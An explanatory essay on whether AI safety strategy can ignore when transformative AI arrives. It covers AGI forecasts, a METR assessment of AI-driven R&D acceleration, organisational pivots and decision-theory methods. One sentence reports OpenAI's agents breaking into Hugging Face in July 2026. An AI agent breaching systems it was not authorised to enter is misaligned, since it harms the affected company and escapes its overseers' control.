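# Can AI safety strategy be independent of when transformative AI arrives?

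## What does "timeline-agnostic" mean, and when is transformative AI expected?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Much of the field's planning depends on when people expect advanced AI to arrive. A researcher who expects machines to outperform people at most intellectual work within two years will tend to choose different projects from one who expects this around 2050, and funders and governments face a similar choice with larger sums. A strategy is *timeline-agnostic* if its supporters claim that the case for it holds whatever one believes about dates. Some people make this claim about their own work, such as basic research on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend (*alignment* research), helping society withstand shocks, or protecting people's ability to think for themselves.

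*Transformative AI* means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, so a company could have AGI in its data centres for some time before society changed much. Definitions of both terms vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other forecasters define it as AI that can do a stated share of office jobs or of remote work. *Superintelligence* goes beyond AGI and roughly means AI that does nearly everything better than any human.

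### A timeline is a probability distribution

A person's *AI timelines* are a probability distribution over the date at which AGI or transformative AI arrives. People usually give only the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not, which leaves out how widely the distribution is spread. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A hypothetical second forecaster could have the same median but be much surer of it, with 25% by 2032 and 75% by 2037. Both would answer "2034" if asked for their timelines. But on Alexander's numbers, a research programme that produces no results before 2028 has about a one in four chance of coming too late, a risk the second forecaster can nearly ignore. Alexander also leaves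 a quarter of his probability for the years after 2045, by which time the second forecaster thinks AGI will almost certainly have arrived.

Planning for a range of arrival dates instead of a single date can change a decision. *Timelines to what? A proposal*, a post from the newsletter Multiplier, considers someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree makes each later year of work 40% more effective, but this advantage disappears after 2036. If transformative AI arrives exactly at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effectiveness equal seven ordinary years. When the post replaces the single date with a range of dates, the degree comes out slightly ahead. The gain must come from the later dates, because the degree has no advantage if transformative AI arrives earlier. If nothing transformative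 happens before the end of 2036, the graduate has done the equivalent of 11.2 years of work, compared with ten for the non-graduate. The post credits the advice to plan this way to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues for wide distributions in *Broad timelines*.

### Forecasts before November 2026

The latest dates come from a large survey of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. The two 2023 medians are 69 years apart, even though a machine that outperforms humans at every task could presumably do every job. Part of the gap arises because full automation also requires employers to put the machines to work, and part is probably noise, since different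 framings of the same milestone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. The survey is also three years old and predates most of the progress that has since led other forecasters to change their dates.

Other methods give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that the central estimates from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate computing power fall in the 2030s. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the expected wait for "weak" and "strong" AGI fell from 50 years to five (counted from 2025), even on questions that also require robotics skills. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose forecasts Multiplier roughly adopts, gives about a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by September 2028, and about 50% by March 2031.

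The case for later dates rests on possible obstacles to progress as well as on old surveys. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists several. Improving AI might be much harder at the top of the human range than at the bottom, because there are fewer examples to learn from. Systems that cannot learn continuously on the job might stay unfit for many kinds of work. A worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress more than expected. For dates past 2045, Alexander relies mainly on the possibility that he is wrong about everything, and he tries to give some weight to the view of capable people who regard AI as a normal technology. When he wrote this, the forecasters he mostly defers to expected later dates than they do now.

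### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

Many of those dates moved after 5 November 2026, when METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a study of how much AI is speeding up its own development. The concern is that if AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more, progress could accelerate sharply once AI does most of the research. Forecasters call this an *intelligence explosion*. A few companies hold nearly all the relevant evidence, and one of them, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access.

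A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the work. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a benchmark-based score of model ability. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) quotes the central result that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration.

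In informal polls and interviews from the same investigation, employees with access to the most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure deserves less weight than the twofold gain in the pace of model improvement, because it measures people's own estimates of their productivity, which don't bear directly on timelines as the pace of model improvement does.

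The public evidence for the twofold figure is incomplete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remain significantly uncertain. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check.

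Lorica notes that the estimate from public evidence ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. A value of 1.1 would mean the company's progress had barely sped up, and 2.9 would mean it was making nearly three years of former progress in one. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply well to messier work. Outsiders cannot narrow the range themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement of material they will not see.

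On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent because developers set early-warning thresholds to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

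### Forecasts since then

The sharpest revision came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. One milestone the group forecasts is the *Automated Coder*, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Another is the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which arrives when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same three forecasters, shortened their timelines only slightly. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they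 all now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their reasoning starts from METR's doubling and METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which together put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But a doubled pace would lead to an automated researcher next year only if the acceleration compounds, with each improvement in AI producing a further gain in speed. No one has observed how this feedback loop behaves when AI labour is abundant and computing power is scarce. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought them very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

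Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on planning for short timelines, moved in the same direction. He now puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes to slow development, and he recommends a change of work to match. His AGI forecast has changed twice, and anyone planning by his median would have gained about two years and then lost them within ten months. In the original version of *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he expected AGI by the end of 2027. In February 2026, in a note kept in the post, he moved his median to the end of 2029 because his predictions for 2025 had been too bullish and real-world effects had been smaller than he expected. In the latest edit, on 17 November, he moved it back to around the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report.

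The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the report seriously but does not go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also questions why the report should have changed anyone's views so much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

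Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, is at the far end of the range. He sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or a government will fall. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of an overthrow next May an outlier, and reports that even among people who fear such outcomes, the consensus is a few years, not a few months. The magazine also notes that this circle is small, which matters when weighing the forecasts. The AI Futures Project and Jurkovic both revised their forecasts based on the same partly redacted report, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

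| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Condition or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | Answers from 2023 |
| AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | Answers from 2023 |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 | Written before the November revisions |
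| Greenblatt, in Multiplier | Full automation of AI research and development | Median March 2031 | Approximate, at second hand |
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Jurkovic | AI able to do 95% of the remote labour of 2022 | Median around end of 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 | No slowdown interventions |

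The last column matters as much as the dates because a forecast that assumes no slowdown leaves out every future in which governments or companies slow AI development. It will therefore usually be earlier than the same person's forecast with everything considered. For example, according to a comment under the original post, Jurkovic at the time expected AGI in 2027 but put his median for superintelligence at around mid 2029, largely because of possible treaties, pauses, sabotage and war.

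### Timelines to what?

The table also mixes milestones that may lie far apart. Alexander separates them on Astral Codex Ten. His "diffusion gap" is the time between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually *does* half of them. He gives it a 50% chance of lasting less than ten years, and compares it to the personal computer, which took about twenty years to spread. His "superhuman gap" runs from the same starting point to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and he gives it a 50% chance of lasting less than four years. On these numbers, superhuman AI would usually arrive before offices had finished adopting human-level AI. A forecaster could therefore expect automated AI research in 2027 and wide economic effects in the 2040s without contradiction.

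Forecasters disagree about whether the gaps are that long. Jurkovic thinks that definitions hardly matter, because systems will meet nearly every definition of AGI soon after AI automates AI research. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* takes the opposite view, doubting that a data centre full of artificial geniuses, largely cut off from the rest of the economy, would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or design tiny killer drones. If that is right, knowing when AI research will be automated is much less useful for predicting when other capabilities will arrive.

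Even a single milestone can be hard to identify. A commenter on Ord's *Broad timelines* objected that nobody knows how to test for the moment when "AI could take over from humanity", and people will probably argue for years over whether it has passed. Mowshowitz lists other milestones people may be forecasting, including the first effects in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome, and a visible takeover by AI.

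Multiplier proposes that planners estimate when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, rather than when AI will reach a given capability. Greenblatt's timeline, for example, is fairly short for capability but long for these decisions. His median for full automation of AI research is March 2031, yet he places only about 15% of the decisions' total importance before 2029 and 25% from 2029 to 2032. The remaining 60% falls later, with 40% of the total falling after 2036.

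### What a timeline-agnostic strategy can claim

Sarma and colleagues recommend that investment in innovation proceed continuously "regardless of timeline beliefs". The phrase sounds clear, but a reader could take it to mean that some investment always beats none, that the money could never do more good elsewhere, or that the same investments are right for 2028 and for 2050. Each reading makes a separate claim and needs separate evidence. (In the phrase "on every timeline" the word has a looser sense than before: it means one possible arrival date, not a distribution over dates.)

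Suppose a small team wants to build a tool that exposes hidden assumptions in an AI's answers. For example, if an AI system advises a user to take a job abroad because it pays more, the tool would flag the assumption that money matters more to the user than living near family. Let *V(a, t)* be the value of taking action *a* if transformative AI arrives at date *t*.

Work is **worthwhile on every timeline** if doing it is better than doing nothing, whatever the arrival date: *V(tool, t) > V(nothing, t)* for every *t*. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the tool may have helped a few thousand people for a year, and if it arrives in 2050, perhaps many more people for decades. The team has to show a net benefit to users in both cases, but the benefits need not be equally large.

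The tool is **best on every timeline** if no other available use of the same resources does better, whatever the arrival date: *V(tool, t) ≥ V(b, t)* for every *t* and every alternative *b*. The same programmers could spend the next year on security at an AI company, which might matter more if transformative AI is close, or start a long programme to teach reasoning in schools, which might matter more if it is decades away. To make this claim, the team must show that its tool does at least as well as each alternative, even on the dates that most favour that alternative.

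**The same content on every timeline.** In this sense, the team would build the same thing in the same way no matter when transformative AI arrives. Anyone who claims this has to deny that the right plan depends on how much time is left. With a year to go, the team might add a plain checklist to the chat assistants that people already use, whereas with twenty years it might first run long trials to learn whether such warnings improve anyone's reasoning.

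A project that is best on every timeline is also at least as good as doing nothing, because doing nothing is always an alternative. Whether the project's content should change with the timeline is a separate question. The tool could be worthwhile on every timeline but need one design in 2028 and another in 2050. It could also keep the same design on every timeline but be worthless on the shortest ones, if its *payoff time*, the time from the start of the work to its first useful effect, were longer than the time remaining.

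## How have forecasts changed what people work on?

People who come to expect transformative AI sooner have a reason to drop projects that take a long time to produce results and take up faster ones. It is harder to establish whether they do. Most of the evidence comes from organisations and individuals who changed course and publicly explained why. Their explanations are fairly reliable about what they stopped and started, but less so about their reasons, because they usually hope that others will follow.

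A survey could show how typical the best-known cases are, but none seems to have asked AI safety researchers for both their timelines and their research agendas and compared the two.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

The clearest case is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. It is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. It used to cover many of the world's problems, but on 20 March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to a world with AGI go safely, partly because its staff thought it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030 (80,000 Hours, 2025).

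The full statement, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), adds that this was much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also gives reasons that don't mention a year, namely that few people work on the risks and that there is limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms settle.

80,000 Hours stopped nearly all research into careers unrelated to AI and expected to publish no new articles on topics not relevant to AGI. It also cut back its work building the effective altruism community. Instead, it planned more research on AI risk, more headhunting for AI safety jobs, and more podcasts and videos about AI. It planned for roughly 80% of its new content to be about AGI, according to one reader's account, *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*.

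The organisation kept some of its older work because doing so took little effort. Old articles and interviews stayed online. The job board still lists jobs outside AI, though with a higher bar, since listing them hardly interferes with finding AI jobs. Writing a new article on another subject, however, takes time that the same staff could spend on AI. The organisation also went ahead with a general career guide, which was nearly finished and had a publisher.

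The change was smaller than it looks, however, because 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 and many of its staff already regarded it as their most important priority. Its career advisers had been giving preference to people interested in AI risk, whereas the podcast had covered a wider range of topics and so had more to change. The shorter forecast therefore explains, at most, why the organisation gave up most of its other work, not why it cared about AI.

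A critic objected that 80,000 Hours was treating the question of how to do the most good as settled, with only the details of AI left to work out. Arden Koehler, replying for the organisation, pointed out that people and organisations trying to do good have always needed some intermediate outcome to aim at. That is a fair answer to the charge that 80,000 Hours had changed its values. But if a forecast helped it choose that outcome, it has to recheck the choice whenever the forecast changes.

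### MacAskill's proposal for effective altruism

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours and helped start effective altruism, wants the whole movement to help make the transition to a post-AGI society go well. In *Effective Altruism in the Age of AGI* (2025), he proposes that it do so while continuing its work on causes such as global health and factory farming. He rejects the views that it should slowly fade or retreat to its established causes.

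MacAskill's list of problems extends well beyond alignment to include the moral status of AI systems, the character that companies give their models, the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power, and the effect of AI on how people reason and make decisions together. He argues that these problems matter a great deal and that very few people work on them. He also thinks effective altruists have the right habits for working on such unfamiliar problems, including a willingness to change their minds and to take the scale of a problem seriously.

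This case depends less on dates than the 80,000 Hours announcement did. It needs AGI to be reasonably likely within the careers of people who are choosing their work now, but it would still hold if the expected date moved from 2030 to 2040. Someone who expected AGI in 2090 would have much less reason to accept it. It is weak evidence about behaviour, because a proposal shows what its author wants people to work on but not whether they have switched to it.

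### MIRI gives up on solving alignment in time

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed course earlier. It was one of the first organisations to do alignment research, which was its main work for most of its history. In 2023 it adopted three objectives, which its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, set out publicly in 2024. It would try to increase the chance of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain the danger to a broad audience, and continue some research, which would probably rank below the other two.

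In a reply under a forum post by Roko, a member of MIRI's communications team reported that the institute was doing much less alignment research than before. It had set up a technical governance team and a communications team, and it did some work in Washington, within the limits US law places on lobbying by charities.

MIRI's stated reason has more to do with whether the alignment problem will be solved before transformative AI arrives than with the year AI arrives. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute had become increasingly pessimistic that humanity would solve the problem "in time". A person can reach that conclusion by expecting AI sooner or by expecting alignment research to take longer. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) emphasised the second, writing that the research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster.

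Politics also influenced MIRI's change. Bourgon wrote that the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers and the public much more willing to discuss extinction risk, and that governments now seemed more likely to act. MIRI could have changed its priorities for that reason alone, even if its timelines had stayed the same, so its case is weaker evidence than that of 80,000 Hours that forecasts change priorities.

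Forecasts have more visibly affected the order of MIRI's priorities. Its two best-known thinkers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, believe that humanity should first make people more intelligent, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. A reader of MIRI's update asked why the institute didn't work on that directly. Another reader thought the technology was many decades away and extremely dangerous AI probably only a few years away. Anyone who accepts both estimates has to seek a halt to AI development first, because the technology would otherwise come too late. The first reader still saw a case for starting early, since a halt might be short and a research field takes time to build.

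Another commenter expected the change to do net harm, since MIRI would probably gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. The objection applies to any organisation that publicly changes course because it believes time is short. If its forecast is wrong, the people it persuaded to leave a field may not come back.

### Jurkovic's advice for three years and for one

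Nikola Jurkovic has written advice for two different horizons. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he told readers how to act if they expected AGI around the end of 2027. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, published on 13 November 2026, Jurkovic (2026) gave new advice for almost the same arrival date. Because the posts differ much more in the time remaining than in the expected date, comparing them can show what one person drops as AGI gets closer.

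| Subject | Three-year post | Summary of the one-year post |
|---|---|---|
| Careers | Get hired where decisions happen; stay eligible for a security clearance | Most non-technical people should switch to lobbying or to advocacy aimed at AI companies |
| Government | Prepare plans for when the US government takes control of AI companies | Lobby California now; lobby Washington if a much worse incident occurs |
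| Pausing development | Build the means to pause in case companies cannot show that continuing is safe | Achieve a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months |
| Researchers outside AI companies | Favour work that the companies will actually use | Measure AI progress and gather evidence of risk |
| Alignment and control | Quickly find safe ways to delegate research to AI agents | Keep some people on this in case superintelligence comes soon |
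| Security | Stop states and other bad actors from stealing advanced models | Not mentioned |
| Personal preparation | Adjust investments, protect health, build resilience | Not mentioned |

The summary of Jurkovic's newer post omits most of the preparation he called for in the earlier one. He had wanted people with relevant expertise to become known to important decision-makers, so that a government taking over AI development would put the right people in charge. He had also wanted ways to survive the international tension that AGI would cause, and he put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at about 15%. Any summary leaves things out, so these omissions are weaker evidence than the changes of emphasis.

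Jurkovic's emphasis has changed most on pausing AI development. With three years left, he treated a pause as a fallback in case nobody could show that continuing was safe. With one year left, he thinks that in many of the futures where the leading company doesn't solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, only a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months would avoid catastrophe. He prefers routes that could work within that time, such as AI companies slowing down on their own or California acting through a law or an executive order. He recommends lobbying Congress or the Trump administration only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

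In both posts, Jurkovic wants people to work on controlling the first AI agents that will take over research from humans, and he wants companies to devote enough of their computing power to safety. In the first post, he advised readers to concentrate on what had to happen before AGI and to discount projects that suited a 20-year timeline. In the second, he applies the same rule to a much shorter period.

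Less time cannot explain everything that changed, though. In the three-year post, Jurkovic left the AI safety community off his list of important players and expected outside researchers to become largely irrelevant once AI did most of the research. In the one-year post, he lists outside assessors first among his technical recommendations. By his earlier reasoning, a shorter horizon alone should have made outsiders less important. A better explanation is that METR's work at Anthropic showed, between the two posts, that outsiders could matter.

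The newer post also contains some evidence that forecasts have changed people's work less than one might think. Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are not pursuing plans that could produce results within 6 to 12 months. This is one person's impression, and he offers it as an argument for switching. Many of these people had been hearing about three-year timelines since at least the first post, so if he is right, a large part of the field did not change its plans in response to the forecast.

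Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence cannot arrive in 2027, or if it assumes superintelligence must arrive then and includes no fallback. The second point is a reason for caution about switching completely. A campaign for a Californian law could meet his standard if the law would still be useful in 2032, but a person who gives up a degree, spends their savings and insists that disaster will come by next Christmas probably would not.

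### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of AI safety often claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. If so, short timelines could change priorities well beyond the AI safety community. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025).

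In three preregistered online survey experiments, a total of 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then reported how much they worried about different risks. Participants worried far more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms.

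This is the best-designed evidence on the subject, because Hoes and Gilardi controlled what people read. It is strong evidence against the idea that headlines about extinction make the public less concerned about other things. But the finding does not extend easily to funders and researchers. A member of the public can worry about one more thing without worrying less about the others, but a foundation that gives a million dollars to alignment research cannot give the same million to work on biased hiring software, and a researcher who spends a year on one project cannot spend that year on another. When 80,000 Hours stopped writing about nuclear war, its staff may have cared about it as much as before.

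The experiments also tested messages about what AI might do, which differ from forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. A headline warning that AI could end humanity gives no reason to prefer a two-year project to a ten-year one. To learn whether dates change priorities, researchers would have to give different arrival dates to people who control money or working time and record how they use those resources.

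### Which came first, the forecast or the work?

People who work on urgent AI problems tend to have short timelines, for which there are several possible explanations. They may have changed their work because their forecasts changed. They may instead have chosen the work first, perhaps because it was interesting or well paid, and then found the forecasts that justify it more convincing (*reverse causation*). Or they may have picked up both the work and the forecasts from the people around them.

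An exchange under *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* shows how hard it is to tell whether forecasts shape people's priorities or priorities shape their forecasts. One commenter offered Jurkovic a $10,000 bet that superintelligence would not arrive by a given date, and planned to give any winnings to animal welfare charities. The commenter doubted short timelines and thought AI safety was a worse use of money than leading global health charities. Jurkovic believed in short timelines and worked on AI. Each person's forecast supported their priorities. Doubts about short timelines may have led the commenter to animal welfare, or a commitment to animals may have made those doubts more persuasive. The correlation would look the same either way.

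Selection makes the problem worse. If people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join AI safety organisations, and people who expect it late are more likely to leave, those organisations will be full of people with short timelines even if no one has changed projects because of a forecast. A one-off survey of researchers would therefore settle very little. It would be better to ask the same people every few months what they expect and what they are working on, and see which changes first.

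80,000 Hours is the only organisation here for which the order of forecasts and priorities is known. It prioritised AI several years before it forecast a short timeline, which fits the idea that working on AI may have led to the forecast. It decided to drop other subjects after its forecast had shortened, as one would expect if the forecast influenced that decision. But a decade of studying AI risk and talking to people who work on it could have produced both the shorter forecast and the narrower focus.

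Peer influence is plausible because the community is small. Mother Jones notes that Paul Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra, two of the people most alarmed in November 2026, are married. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties don't make a forecast wrong, and people who know one another may be looking at the same good evidence. But the ties do mean that if twenty people in this circle shorten their timelines and change jobs in the same month, an outsider should not count them as twenty separate cases of a forecast changing someone's work.

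The events of that month partly fit this picture. If Mowshowitz is right that people could have made many of their revisions months earlier, a prominent report that everyone discussed at once did more to change their minds than the evidence had when they came across it on their own.

### Did priorities move back when forecasts did?

In early 2026, some forecasts shifted to later dates, which provides a rough test of whether forecasts affect what people work on. If short timelines had caused people to change their work, longer ones should have reversed at least part of that change.

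Changing forecasts do not seem to have changed what 80,000 Hours works on. Through January 2026 its statement referred to AGI by 2030. The organisation then changed this to AGI "within the next decade" but kept its strategy. A footnote explained that it now thought arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely than arrival by 2030, with a probability below half for each. A reader could conclude that the date had never mattered to the argument. More charitably, the narrower focus makes sense whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2034, since in either case laws and norms may still be open to influence and few people work on the risks. On both readings, the argument depended less on "by 2030" than the phrase's place in the opening lines suggested.

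Another explanation is that an organisation that has hired headhunters, built a video team and told its audience that AI comes first would lose a good deal by changing back, so a modest revision to the forecast may not be enough to move it. 80,000 Hours said it would have a fairly high threshold for changing its overall approach, although it also planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. In 2025, a forum user called untanglerfish had asked for a firmer, public commitment to return to the broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. Such a rule would have let outsiders check whether the strategy depended on the forecast.

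Jurkovic's case is less informative. He left the advice in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* unchanged when he lengthened his timelines in February 2026, but he had written it for readers who expected AGI within three years, so his own change of mind gave him no reason to rewrite it.

METR's report had already shortened several people's timelines by later in November 2026, when OpenAI published its own research on how far AI speeds up AI development. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in the rate at which its models improve, even though many of its employees use AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. The magazine also describes OpenAI's data as richer than METR's. People who took up lobbying for a pause because of the first report now have some evidence against its forecast. This sets up a better test of whether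 forecasts move work in both directions. If they do, some of these people should go back to slower projects, or at least explain why they trust the result from Anthropic more.

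## When can a decision ignore the arrival date?

Whether a new forecast is a good reason to change projects depends on how much each project's value varies with the arrival date. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, has a standard method for working this out.

### Expected value

To find a project's *expected value*, a planner lists the possible arrival dates, estimates how much good the project would do in each case, multiplies each estimate by the probability of that date, and adds up the results. If *V(a, t)* is again the value of taking action *a* when transformative AI arrives at date *t*, and *p(t)* is the probability of that date, then

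*EV(a) = Σ p(t) × V(a, t)*

where Σ means "add up over all the dates". Someone who wants to do the most good on average chooses the project with the highest total.

Suppose a funder can afford only one of three projects. A safety tool would help AI developers catch dangerous behaviour in their models, but the developers would probably replace it within twenty years. A deliberation tool would help large groups of citizens discuss policy, but would take some years to become widely used. A long education programme would teach reasoning in schools, but would achieve little until its pupils grew up. The values in this table are made up and have no unit.

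| Project | Arrival in 2 years | Arrival in 10 years | Arrival in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tool | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Deliberation tool | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Education programme | 0 | 2 | 12 |

The funder consults three advisers, who accept these values but have different timelines. The first gives a 50% chance of arrival in two years, 30% in ten years and 20% in twenty. For this adviser, the safety tool's expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.6. The same calculation gives the other totals.

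| Probability of arrival in 2, 10 and 20 years | Safety tool | Deliberation tool | Education programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | **6.6** | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 4.8 | **5.4** | 3.6 |
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 3.6 | 5.3 | **6.8** |

Each project is the best choice on one adviser's timeline, so the advisers' disagreement about dates alone leads them to recommend three different projects. The safety tool and the deliberation tool are both worthwhile on every timeline, but the funder still has to consider the date to choose between them.

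### Dominance

A planner can sometimes compare two options without knowing how likely each arrival date is. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every date and better on at least one. Suppose engineers can build a better deliberation tool for the same price, with values of 5, 7 and 5 instead of 4, 6 and 5. The funder can drop the old design because the new one is at least as good on every date, so its expected value cannot be lower, whatever the probabilities are.

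Only a project that is best on every timeline can be chosen without estimating how likely each arrival date is. If a rival does better on even one date, anyone who is sure enough of that date should choose the rival. None of the funder's three projects qualifies, since each is best for only one date.

A weaker kind of independence, in which the decision needs only a rough forecast, is probably more common. Suppose everyone agrees that arrival in twenty years has a 20% chance, and they disagree only about how to divide the other 80% between two years and ten. The safety tool then has the highest expected value whenever the chance of arrival in two years is above 27.5%. Someone who puts that chance at 35% and someone who puts it at 75% can therefore fund the same tool without settling their disagreement.

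Dominance can also mislead when the choice itself affects the arrival date. Imagine that alignment research is worth 3 if transformative AI arrives in two years and 8 if it arrives in ten, while a campaign to slow AI development is worth 2 and 7. Research is better on both dates. But suppose the later date has a 20% chance if the funder funds research and an 80% chance if it funds the campaign. The expected value of research is then 4 and that of the campaign is 6, because the campaign makes the better outcome more likely. One reader of *Broad timelines* thinks the AI safety field puts too much work into solving alignment and too little into lengthening timelines. Whether or not that is true, nobody can judge a campaign for a pause while treating the arrival date as fixed.

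### Minimax regret

A funder who distrusts all forecasts might look for a rule that uses no probabilities. The best known is *minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Under this rule, the funder chooses the project whose largest regret, across all the possible arrival dates, is smallest. *Regret* is how much less the chosen project is worth than the best project for the actual arrival date. If the funder pays for the education programme and transformative AI arrives in two years, the regret is 10, because the safety tool would have been worth 10 and the programme is worth nothing.

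| Project | Regret at 2 years | Regret at 10 years | Regret at 20 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tool | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Deliberation tool | 6 | 0 | 7 | **7** |
| Education programme | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The deliberation tool wins when every column is included. If the funder rules out twenty years and removes that column, the largest regrets become 2 for the safety tool, 6 for the deliberation tool and 10 for the education programme, so the safety tool wins. If the funder removes the two-year column instead, they become 10, 7 and 4, and the education programme wins. The choice is therefore not timeline-agnostic. A funder who refuses to say how likely each date is must still decide which dates are possible, and here that decision alone can make any of the three projects win.

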